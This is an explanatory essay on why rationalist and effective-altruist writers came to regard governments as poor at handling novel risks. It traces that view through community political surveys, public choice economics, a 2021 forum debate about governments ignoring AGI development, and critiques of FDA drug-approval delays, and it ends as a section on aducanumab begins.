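# Rationalist and effective-altruist judgments of government competence, from the FDA to COVID-19 and AI

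## Who judged governments incompetent, and what did they mean?

Over roughly two decades, many writers in the overlapping rationalist and effective-altruist communities came to believe that governments handle unfamiliar risks badly. Their early examples came from economics and from criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise drugs, vaccines and many medical tests before anyone can sell them. Many saw the COVID-19 pandemic as confirmation, and some then extended the view to artificial intelligence. They reasoned that governments had long experience of epidemics, years of warnings and strong reasons to act, yet many still failed at basic tasks. They argued that advanced AI is stranger than a virus and may leave less time to correct mistakes, so governments will probably handle it no better and perhaps worse.

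### The two communities

The rationalists are a group centered on a few websites about good reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The economist Robin Hanson started the first, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its early material. Yudkowsky's essays became the core of LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong, launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013. He deleted it in 2020 when a newspaper planned to print his real surname, and returned the next year with Astral Codex Ten.

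Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. The movement took shape around 2010, and much of its public debate happens on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Effective altruists and rationalists share many members. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 28% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% answered "sorta".

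Neither group is large. The economics writer Noah Smith made a rough estimate in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021), a reply to a newspaper article that had presented Slate Star Codex as a guide to how the technology industry thinks. About 8,000 people answered the blog's 2020 survey, some 40% of them in computing, while the San Francisco Bay Area had around 387,000 technology workers. Even if the blog had four times as many readers as survey respondents, and all of them worked in Bay Area technology, they would make up 8.3% of that workforce.

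Their opinion of governments carried weight because money and careers went with it. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that respondents ranked risks from AI, along with global health and poverty, as the most pressing causes. Someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI can work on making AI systems safe or on policy, and the less they expect of governments, the better the technical work looks. Among highly engaged effective altruists in 2024, 22.1% gave research as their main career strategy and 12.8% gave government and policy. These figures give an idea of how many people had a practical stake in the question, but the gap between them doesn't measure distrust of government, because the research figure covers every subject and many other things affect a choice of career.

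The main dates are these:

- 1962: the US Congress passes the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which oblige drug makers to prove to the FDA that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe.
- 2006: Overcoming Bias begins.
- 2020: COVID-19 spreads worldwide, and the World Health Organization calls it a pandemic in March.
- 2023: AI policy becomes a subject for heads of government. Britain hosts an international AI safety summit in November and creates its AI Safety Institute, and many effective altruists turn towards policy work.

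### Are they libertarians?

LessWrong has asked its users about their politics since 2009. Their answers only partly support the suspicion that these judgments were ideological, and that people who already disliked the state found in each new event the failure they were looking for.

| Year | Responses to survey | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
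| 2009 | 166 | 45% | 38.4% | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36% | 27.5% | 3% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 4.5% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 23.1% | under 2% |
| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 2% |

Libertarians were the largest group at the start, though never a majority. Liberals had overtaken them by *2012 Survey Results*, which had seven times as many respondents. Libertarians came first again in *2022 Survey Results*, but that survey was very small, and its organiser admitted mistakenly letting people write in their own labels, which probably split the responses.

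Some of the movement in the table is due to wording. According to *2014 Survey Results*, the organiser changed the label "Socialist" to "Social Democratic" that year but kept the same description, and about eight percentage points of respondents moved there from "Liberal". The same survey also had a longer list of options, from which 12.8% of respondents chose "left-libertarian" and 10.9% plain "libertarian". So the share who were libertarian in the usual American sense may have been closer to a tenth than a quarter.

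Alexander's readers also lean left. Of 5,335 people who placed themselves on a ten-point scale for *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), 58.9% were clearly left of centre and 31.9% right of it. A visitor could easily have thought otherwise, because the most frequent commenters were further right. Readers who never commented averaged 4.5 on the scale, where higher means more conservative, while the 45 people who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. Years later, Alexander found a similar gap. The comment section had seemed full of demands for harsher punishment, but in *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and only 7.4% viewed Donald Trump favourably.

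*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a rough comparison of Astral Codex Ten survey respondents with the American public, classifies 65% of the respondents as Democrats, 10% as Republicans and 22% as "other", which includes both libertarians and socialists. Its author warns that AI wrote much of the analysis code and that readers should be suspicious of it, but a modest error would not change the finding that Democrats far outnumber Republicans.

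Effective altruists are further left still. In their 2024 survey, 70% placed themselves on the left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose "libertarian". All these surveys rely on volunteers, and nobody knows how well the volunteers represent the rest of their communities. Still, none of the surveys found a libertarian majority in either community.

Libertarian ideas still matter, because a quarter of LessWrong is a lot of libertarians and their kind of argument could persuade people who would never take the label. One commenter on *Survey Results*, the thread for the 2009 survey, said the libertarian writing they had read was mostly by economists, who argued that governments get worse results than people acting for themselves. A social democrat can accept that claim about consequences in many cases without thinking that taxation is theft.

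There are signs that many in the community who were not libertarians also had a low opinion of how governments make decisions. In 2017 Alexander gave a slightly edited version of his blog's reader survey to about a hundred paid online workers in the United States and Britain. Their average position on the left–right scale, 4.5, was almost identical to that of the readers. The only large policy difference was on the minimum wage, which almost all the workers wanted to raise, while the readers were evenly balanced. On LessWrong, liberals and social democrats outnumbered libertarians by more than two to one. When its 2023 survey asked how far people agreed, on a scale from one to five, that "the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits", the average answer was 2.0.

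### A forum exchange in 2021

By the second winter of the pandemic, that opinion had extended to AI. On 23 December 2021, Ozzie Gooen (2021) posted *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies openly said they were trying to build it. Gooen wrote that officials would have visited a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal, but that these companies drew "crickets" from governments.

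Gooen had first posted the question on Facebook and listed the explanations that readers offered there: that the companies were absurdly overconfident, that AGI would arrive gradually and give no single firm a decisive lead, and that governments are "dramatically incompetent." Gooen thought the last was true "to an extent", but added that official inattention can end very quickly, particularly in the United States, so the problem might be temporary.

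Others on the forum rejected the premise. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, answered that governments were already regulating and investing in existing AI, and would pay more attention as more powerful systems approached, as they had with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Belfield also put transformative AI "several decades away", which another reader immediately disputed, citing an estimate of more than a 10% chance by 2036. Belfield's prediction about government attention looked much more plausible within two years, though the timeline now looks too long.

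A commenter who worked in data science raised a different objection, having never met anyone outside effective altruism who expected computers to take over the world within decades. If nearly everybody thought the danger remote, a government that ignored it shared a common opinion, which could be mistaken without making the government unusually incompetent. Meanwhile, the AI company Anthropic had recently raised $124 million, and Gooen believed most of it came from people close to effective altruism.

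### Four meanings of "incompetent"

The participants agreed more on calling governments "incompetent" than on what the word meant. Their examples contain at least four claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false.

Some critics were talking about officials' aims, arguing that officials may fully understand a danger and still have no reason to put it first. One participant in Gooen's thread, drawing on an interview with Barack Obama, suggested that sensible politicians see the case for worrying about advanced AI but must win the next election, with voters who think even less far ahead. This argument is close to public choice, the branch of economics that explains political outcomes by the incentives of voters, officials and interest groups.

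Others meant a lack of knowledge. Charles Guthmann pointed out that members of the US House of Representatives were on average 58 years old and senators 64, and that most came from politics, business or law. He also asked how many military leaders would know what Python, a common programming language, is. This is rather weak evidence, since legislators and generals can hire people who know these things. Gooen replied that some specialised group in the military or the intelligence agencies might well be following AGI closely, but admitted to seeing no sign of one.

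A government may also be unable to carry out a decision, which political scientists call a lack of state capacity. David Manheim described legal obstacles of this kind. If the Defense Department noticed something alarming at an AI company, it could not publicly interfere with domestic business. The FBI could enforce only existing laws, and Congress, which could write new ones, was "really fundamentally broken". Manheim did not think this made the agencies incompetent. Such limits are part of what separates a liberal state from a dictatorship. Manheim thought the critical mistake was picturing "government" as a single actor that sees a problem and then either acts or doesn't.

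The last claim is that outsiders cannot influence governments, however good their arguments. Gooen's puzzle is an example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had spoken publicly about the danger, but seven years later Gooen could find almost no official response. Guthmann thought part of the problem was who goes into government. Young people with technical training were starting to take AGI seriously, but none of Guthmann's friends would ever run for office or join the military.

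People often use a single case to support several of these claims at once. Jackson Wagner listed things that governments could do about future pandemics but mostly were not doing, such as improving ventilation, stocking better protective equipment and developing vaccines in advance against likely viruses. None of these needed a scientific breakthrough, and COVID-19 had made the need obvious. Another reader called this "just straight-up government incompetence". That may be right, but the list alone doesn't show what kind of incompetence it was. Ignorance seems unlikely, since the measures were well known. Politicians may have seen no votes in preparing for the next pandemic, or health agencies may have lacked the staff, money and legal powers to do it.

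The difference matters because the remedies differ. Better advisers can help a government that lacks knowledge, but they do little for one whose leaders gain nothing by acting. A government with weak agencies may still carry out a measure that needs little administration. For someone choosing between a laboratory job and a policy job, the chance of influencing policy matters more than the government's general competence, since a very capable government may ignore a good outside proposal that a less capable one might adopt. A slow vaccine approval is much stronger evidence about an agency's aims and procedures than about whether a well-placed adviser could have changed them.

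## Why did many rationalists expect governments to fail before 2020?

Rationalists took many of their arguments about officials' motives from public choice, a field that a few economists began developing in the late 1950s. Economists had usually treated government as a remedy for failing markets and asked what it should do. Public choice economists assumed that politicians, officials and voters are about as self-interested as buyers and sellers, and asked how a government of such people would behave.

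### How a bad rule survives

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) assumed that politicians want office for its income, prestige and power, and choose policies to win votes much as firms choose products to make money. That need not be harmful, since a baker who only wants money can still sell good bread. But voters have little reason to learn which party would serve them better, because learning takes time and helps them only if their vote decides the election. If the right result is worth $10,000 to a voter, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million, then voting correctly is worth a tenth of a cent. Most people therefore rely on what they hear from friends or on the radio, which economists call rational ignorance. Everyone might be better off if the whole electorate studied policy, but studying it alone benefits only people who enjoy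 politics or hope to influence it.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) explained who would usually influence government. Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group leave the work of advancing a shared interest to others, because each member benefits whether or not they help and one person's help makes no noticeable difference. Small groups do better, especially if one member would gain enough to pay for the whole effort alone. Many social scientists had instead assumed that people with a shared interest will act together to advance it.

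Suppose a restriction on imports costs 300 million people $1 each per year and gives ten domestic firms $20 million each. The public loses $300 million and the firms gain $200 million, so the country is $100 million worse off. If a campaign to keep the rule costs $5 million, any one of the firms would profit by paying for all of it. A $5 million campaign for repeal would need five million people to give the whole dollar they stand to save, and each would do better to keep it and hope that the others pay. Most will never hear of the rule, because reading an article about it takes more than a dollar's worth of time. A politician who votes for repeal angers ten well-informed donors and pleases almost nobody. The public could pay the firms $200 million to give up the rule and still come out ahead, but no one is in a position to collect the money.

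The result depends on how the cost is spread. If a single retail chain bore $30 million of it, that chain would have more at stake than any of the ten firms and would fight the rule hard.

Olson had some evidence for this pattern. In a congressional index of American lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 out of 1,247 represented business. Many trade associations were tiny. Of the 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But Olson noted that while single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, business as a whole, which has the usual problems of a large group, had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare laws. Some large groups did manage to organise. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with journals and help against malpractice suits, and gained political power as a by-product.

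Olson's last examples were groups with no effective lobby, including consumers, taxpayers and the "multitudes" who want to avoid war or an economic depression. People who want to avoid a pandemic are in much the same position.

### Too much government

Olson's argument is about who gets favours from the state. Other public choice economists tried to show that governments would also spend too much. The best-known early attempt was Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 book, *The Calculus of Consent*, which examined how different voting rules affect a group's decisions.

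The chapter *Simple Majority Voting* describes a hundred farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads, each of which serves only four or five of them. If they vote on each road separately, no road gets repaired, because about 95 farmers would be paying for a road they never use. So farmers trade votes, each promising to support the repairs of 50 others in return for their support. Those 51 farmers pay only 51% of the bill, so they'll approve repairs that they value at, say, 60% of the total cost, and the other 49 must pay the rest. The other farmers make overlapping deals too, so every road ends up in better condition than the people who live on it would have chosen to pay for themselves.

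Buchanan and Tullock also saw benefits in vote-trading, since it lets a minority that cares intensely about one issue protect itself by giving way on others. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they reasoned that people are safe from harm imposed by their neighbours only if everyone must consent. But unanimous agreement takes a great deal of time and effort to reach, so a sensible group may accept some exploitation in order to be able to decide anything.

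Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that senior officials try to make their agency's budget as large as possible, because their salary, reputation and power all tend to rise with it. They offer the legislature a whole programme for a lump sum, which it can only accept or reject. In Niskanen's numerical example, a private monopoly would produce 50 units of a service, a competitive industry 100, and a government bureau about 167. The bureau's last unit costs $158 to produce but is worth only $33 to the public. An auditor would still find no waste, because the budget exactly covers the cost of producing all the units.

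Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that the result requires the bureau to know its true costs and the legislature not to, so that the bureau can exaggerate the price of any smaller programme. A legislature that could find out the costs, or turn to a competing agency, would get a better deal. Niskanen revised the model in 1975, in ways that The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) calls important.

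Public choice theorists disagreed about whether governments spend too much. Downs argued in 1960 that democratic budgets are too small because voters notice their taxes more readily than remote benefits. For a danger that most people have never experienced, his argument seems to me the same as Olson's point about peace and depressions. It fits the later complaints about empty stockpiles better than Niskanen's model does.

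### Voters who want the wrong thing

The economist Bryan Caplan thought that all this was too kind to the public. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argued that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, which don't cancel out as random ones would. They underestimate markets, distrust trade with foreigners, confuse prosperity with employment, and think the economy is in worse shape than it is. Ignorance alone might do little damage, because if 99% of voters chose at random, they would split evenly between two candidates and the informed 1% would decide the election.

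Caplan's main evidence was a survey that put the same questions to 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. The two groups disagreed sharply. To test whether this was because economists are well paid and right-wing, Caplan estimated what people of average income, job security and politics would believe if they had an economics doctorate. Self-interest accounted for less than 20% of the gap, and allowing for ideology made the gap slightly wider, because the economists were mostly moderate Democrats. This is good evidence that economists' opinions don't come from self-interest, but weaker evidence that the opinions are true, since a doctorate could also teach people to share the same errors. Caplan claimed only that the economists were more likely to be right.

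Caplan and Olson would give incompatible explanations for the same tariff. Olson would say it survives because most people haven't noticed it, so publicity might end it. Caplan thinks most people like tariffs, and that a politician who followed public opinion more closely would make them worse. George Stigler, whose 1971 article began the economic theory of regulation, firmly agreed with Olson on this point and thought it silly to blame centuries of tariffs on confusion. So the claim that "public choice" predicts bad government could rest on either explanation.

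### From George Mason to LessWrong

Rationalists could easily encounter these ideas through George Mason University, in Virginia. Buchanan and Tullock had moved their research centre there in the 1980s. Robin Hanson taught economics there when Overcoming Bias began, and so did Caplan, whom Cato Unbound's *Majority Fools?* introduced as a George Mason economist shortly before his book came out.

Hanson agreed that voters have little reason to form accurate beliefs, and went further in *Politics Isn't About Policy* (2008), which argued that people often use politics to show loyalty and seek status. But he also proposed an unusual remedy called "futarchy", in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and betting markets would choose the policies most likely to raise it. The proposal suggests he did not think collective decisions were hopeless.

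Yudkowsky's *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* (2007), which appeared on the same blog, argued that people evolved to treat political disputes as fights, in which "arguments are soldiers" and criticising one's own side looks like treason. Yudkowsky advised writers to avoid political examples when a neutral one would do, and this became a strong custom on LessWrong. It may have encouraged people there to discuss institutions through abstract models of incentives. Such models cause fewer quarrels than arguments about a particular minister or law, but they also require less knowledge of the minister's daily work.

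Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), about competitions that leave every competitor worse off, gave those models their most memorable form. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm installs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Soon the others switch off their filters too, and the farms earn nothing again.

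A government could solve this by making filters compulsory, and Alexander had earlier used the story in an essay criticising libertarianism. "Meditations on Moloch" applies the same logic to government. Alexander noted that only 9% of Americans approved of Congress, but 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Each representative benefits from serving the home district at everyone else's expense. The essay could therefore lower readers' opinion of legislatures without raising their opinion of markets, which may help to explain why liberals and social democrats on LessWrong also thought poorly of legislatures.

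### *Inadequate Equilibria*

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when a person can reasonably expect to know better than experts and institutions. It gives three causes of institutional failure:

- **The people who decide do not benefit.** They would gain little, or lose something, by doing what would help everyone else. A common complaint about drug regulators, that they suffer more for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, belongs here.
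- **The people who decide cannot get the information.** Somebody else has it, but they have no reliable way to tell that person from the many others who claim to have it.
- **The system is stuck.** It is broken in several places at once, so nobody can improve it alone, even though everyone might be better off if they all changed together. Researchers may dislike the leading academic journals, for instance, but one who stops publishing in them will lose jobs to those who continue.

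None of this applies only to governments, and the book's examples include medicine and academic research. The book also distinguishes between whether a system performs badly and whether an outsider can do anything about it. A badly run system may be very hard to improve because the people who would have to change it have good personal reasons not to.

The opening example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economics bloggers who thought the bank's monetary policy was far too tight, Yudkowsky came to believe that the policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank's governors would not have received any of that money, and unconventional policy could have damaged their reputations. In 2013 new leaders loosened policy sharply, growth picked up, and Yudkowsky took this as support for the bloggers. One country's recovery can have many causes, so this is only modest evidence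 about monetary policy. The episode also complicates the case for pessimism about governments, since the bank changed course after an election brought in a prime minister who wanted it to.

The economist Scott Sumner had drawn a similar lesson from the recession of 2008–09. In an article for Econlib (2020), written as COVID-19 was reaching the United States, Sumner recalled academic papers that described ways to stimulate an economy once interest rates reach zero. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the recession, had been one of the academics discussing such methods, but could not persuade his colleagues. Sumner argued that governments, even with talented people in them, were too big and cumbersome to protect anyone in a crisis, whether a pandemic, an asteroid or "AI run amok".

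One reader answered that South Korea was already testing widely for the virus, and Sumner replied, "Good point." The point was stronger than the exchange suggests, because causes that all democracies share can't by themselves explain why one performs better than another. Voters in every large democracy have little reason to study policy, and small industries everywhere find it easier to organise than consumers do. Public choice gives reasons to expect errors in a certain direction, such as favours for organised producers and neglect of benefits that nobody lobbies for, but much less reason to expect a government to fail at whatever it tries.

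### Reforms that should not have happened

Even the direction that Olson's argument predicts is sometimes wrong. American airlines lobbied for the system of regulation that Congress created in 1938, and for decades it protected them from competition. By the early 1970s, according to the 1983 article *What Makes Reform Happen?*, the board in charge refused even to process applications from new companies that wanted to fly between states. Olson's argument suggests that this system should have lasted, because the airlines were few and well organised while their passengers were many and poorly organised, but it did not last.

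Congress abolished the controls on airline fares and entry in 1978, despite bitter opposition from the industry. Derthick and Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation*, found a similar pattern in trucking and telecommunications between 1975 and 1980. The regulatory commissions, which everyone expected to resist, took the initiative, and influential members of Congress pushed for further deregulation. Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, describes the reforms of the late 1970s as based largely on economic research, though their pace slowed dramatically in the early 1980s.

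McDonnell writes in *What caused airline deregulation* that a robust theory of regulation should also be able to explain deregulation. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, examined whether Stigler's theory could do so. Defenders of the theory can argue that protection collapses once its beneficiaries have little left to protect. A Hoover Institution account describes evidence from 1974 that airlines unable to compete on price competed by running more flights with fewer passengers, which used up most of their extra profits. This supports the argument, but the industry's bitter opposition to deregulation remains hard to understand. The argument also doesn't easily explain the observation in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* that the old controls did not return even though 25 years of competition hurt airlines, their suppliers and unions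 while greatly benefiting unorganised travellers.

Some political scientists had wider doubts. In *Pathologies of rational choice theory*, Green and Shapiro (1994) examined research on voting, parties and collective action, where the assumption of rational self-interest had supposedly been most successful, and judged those successes "deeply suspect". They criticised researchers for framing hypotheses that evidence could hardly refute, selecting favourable cases, and adjusting the theory after each failure. For example, if people vote despite the tiny chance of affecting the result, a theorist can add the assumption that they enjoy voting.

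Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, conceded "a kernel of truth" in the criticism that the theory had run well ahead of the testing. But Johnson thought it reasonable to revise a model that fails and keep the general assumption of rationality, as long as critics have no better theory. Johnson also discussed a study by Green and a colleague of white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing, which sent children to other schools to end racial segregation. Self-interest had little to do with people's opinions of busing, but it helped predict who joined the protests. This is roughly what one would expect if acting on an opinion takes much more effort than holding it.

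Johnson's defence is fair for a research programme but less helpful for forecasting. If theorists can decide after the event what officials were trying to maximise, they can explain both a government that blocks a useful vaccine and one that rushes to buy it. To predict which will happen, they need to know who gains, who can organise and who will get the blame in that particular case.

### State capacity libertarianism

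On 1 January 2020 Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, proposed "state capacity libertarianism" in a blog post. He thought many of the cleverer libertarians had already moved towards this position. They still admired markets and wanted government to attempt less in many areas. But they had noticed that markets need a state that can enforce laws, defend the country and build infrastructure, and that a strong state is different from a very large or tyrannical one. Cowen gave Denmark as an example. Its government was bigger than he would have liked, but it was capable, and Danes were among the freest and most secure people in the world.

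Cowen divided the failures of the United States into two kinds. Many came from excessive regulation, and the usual libertarian remedy of less government applied to them. Others, such as traffic congestion, poor schools and decaying infrastructure, came from a government that couldn't do its job, and shrinking it would not help. In the older argument, both kinds had tended to count as reasons for less government. The same agency can have both problems, and one that forbids too much but lacks the staff to do its work quickly needs less power to forbid things and more money for staff.

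## Does the FDA cost more lives than it saves?

Critics have accused the FDA of forbidding too much and working too slowly since the early 1970s. Many rationalists came to think that the agency's caution had killed a great many people. The argument began with a 1962 law that Congress passed after the United States narrowly avoided widespread birth defects from thalidomide.

Until 1962, a company only had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. It could start selling the drug if the agency raised no objection within a set time, normally 60 days. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was still asking for better safety data in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe deformities in thousands of babies. Within a year, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments,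 which required companies to clear their plans with the FDA before testing a drug on people. Companies also could no longer sell a new drug until the agency had approved it, based on controlled trials showing that it worked.

### Slower than Britain

The pharmacologist William Wardell gave the critics their first systematic evidence. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the drugs that reached the two markets between 1962 and 1971. British regulators also checked new drugs, but they mostly left doctors to judge how well a drug worked. A fuller account by Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, covers 180 drugs:

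| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in both countries, but here first | 43 (by 2.8 years on average) | 25 (by 2.4 years on average) |
| Sold only here at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. The American delay became known as the drug lag.

A longer list of drugs doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, so Wardell asked British specialists what would happen if they lost the drugs that Americans lacked. They expected two thirds of the angina patients who took beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to have worse control of their chest pain without them. The FDA did not approve any beta-blocker for angina until 1973. Wardell and Lasagna acknowledged that these were doctors' impressions. They also looked for evidence that drugs the FDA had kept out had harmed Britons. They found little, because most serious drug reactions came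 from familiar old medicines, and they concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained. But they wrote slightly too early to count practolol, a British beta-blocker that the FDA had not approved. It damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker took it off general sale in the mid-1970s.

Their most frequently repeated number concerns sleeping pills. Overdoses of the older pills often killed people. Nitrazepam was much safer, and Britain had it for five years before the FDA approved any similar sleeping pill. Wardell and Lasagna found 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in two years of American records, which implied at least 3,700 over the five years. They estimated from nitrazepam sales in New Zealand that early approval, with vigorous promotion and official support, could have prevented a third of those deaths, or about 1,200. An article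 on Econlib later attributed more than 3,700 possible deaths to the delay, roughly three times their estimate.

The gap had begun to narrow by 1974, when the British lead in antibacterial drugs disappeared. But *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was still 1.9 years behind on average, with no improvement during the last ten years of the period. The lag was longest for respiratory drugs (5.1 years) and shortest for drugs against infections (0.8 years). Companies may have caused some of the lag, since they decide where to apply first.

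### Before and after 1962

In 1973 Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs introduced in the United States before and after the new law. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients per year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 per year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used a statistical model that fitted the earlier years well to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law. The model predicted 41 per year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which reproduces a critics' guide to the subject. The law therefore seemed to have prevented about 25 new drugs a year.

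Peltzman found that ineffective drugs were as common among the new ones after 1962 as before, which suggests that the missing drugs were not just useless ones. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) also reports his findings that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and caused a net loss of $300–400 million per year through illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, at the University of Chicago, compares the total burden on consumers to a tax of 5–10% on every prescription.

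Nobody could examine drugs that did not exist, so Peltzman had to estimate how many of them doctors and patients would eventually have rejected as ineffective. This assumes that doctors and patients can usually tell whether a drug works, but they often can't, because many patients get better anyway. The decline in new drugs may also have had other causes. Wardell and Lasagna, who largely agreed with Peltzman, accepted that companies might have run out of easy discoveries, and noted that introductions of copycat drugs and combinations were already falling in the late 1950s. Thalidomide probably made companies more cautious too, and would have done so even under the old law. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for such studies among policymakers, and says there is no obvious way to decide who was right.

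### The invisible graveyard

Critics argue that the FDA is too cautious because the public notices one kind of regulatory error more than the other. The agency can approve a bad drug (a Type I error) or keep a good drug from patients (a Type II error). *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* illustrates the difference with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug kills Tommy, television reporters interview his parents and Congress wants to know who approved it. If he dies because the FDA has not yet approved a drug that would have cured him, his parents may never learn that the drug existed. The economist Alex Tabarrok, a colleague of Tyler Cowen's at George Mason, wrote of such deaths in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard."

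Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that he was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign. If something went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

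Suppose that a new drug may be either good or harmful, and that a two-year trial would settle the question. A good drug would save 5,000 lives per year, so waiting for the trial would cause 10,000 deaths. A harmful one, if released at once, would kill 20,000 people before anyone withdrew it. If *p* is the chance that the drug is harmful, waiting prevents 20,000 × *p* deaths on average and causes 10,000 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is therefore better only if *p* is greater than one third. At a 10% chance of harm, waiting would prevent 2,000 expected deaths and cause 9,000.

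Now suppose the official who decides is blamed for every death from a bad drug, but for only one in ten of the deaths from delay. The official would then be blamed for 1,000 deaths from waiting instead of 10,000, so waiting looks better to the official whenever the chance of harm is above about 5%. When that chance is between 5% and 33%, waiting is safer for the official's career but kills more patients, on average, than approving the drug.

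The example assumes that somebody knows the chance of harm. For a chemical that has just left the laboratory, it may well be above a third, and the official's caution does no harm. It is much lower for a drug that a million Britons have already taken for five years, which is why the drug lag was the critics' best case. The victims of delay are also sometimes visible. AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for, organised, and got faster approvals. Olson's theory of lobbying would predict this, since people who share a deadly disease have far more at stake than people who may one day need a drug that nobody has invented.

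### How strong should the evidence be?

If the cost of each mistake depends on the disease, so should the standard of proof. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to calculate the right standard for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States. Regulators normally want a trial that would give a useless drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the number of patients and the pass mark that would do the least total harm to health, counting four kinds of harm:

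- Patients take a useless drug with side effects after the FDA approves it.
- Patients go without a working drug after the FDA rejects it.
- Volunteers take a useless drug during the trial.
- Everyone with the disease waits longer for a working drug because the trial is larger.

They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it caused per patient. They set the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 on the same scale for every disease, and assumed that half of all drugs entering these trials work.

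For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is *D*/2 − ln(*R*)/*D*. Here *D* is the gap between the average scores expected of a working drug and a useless one, in standard errors, and *R* is the harm of rejecting a working drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. If both mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1 and the best mark is halfway between the two average scores. The usual mark is 1.96. For pancreatic cancer, *D* is 2.83 and *R* is about 10, so the best mark falls from the halfway point of 1.42 to about 0.6, which a useless drug would beat by luck 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, *R* is about 0.7, so the best mark rises slightly, from 2.17 to 2.25.

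| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The usual 2.5% significance threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the optimal threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

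These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best figure would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only one Alzheimer's drug in ten worked, which is plausible given how many have failed, their formula would lower the best figure for Alzheimer's to about 1.3% for a trial of the same size, and the FDA's usual standard would be too lax.

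Critics of the FDA tended to cite only half of the paper's result. Tabarrok called the paper excellent in an article whose subtitle described the FDA as "far too conservative". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason, cited it to support the claim that fear of blame had made the agency too cautious, but the paper is about standards of proof and has no evidence about fear of blame.

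### Scott Alexander and aducanumab

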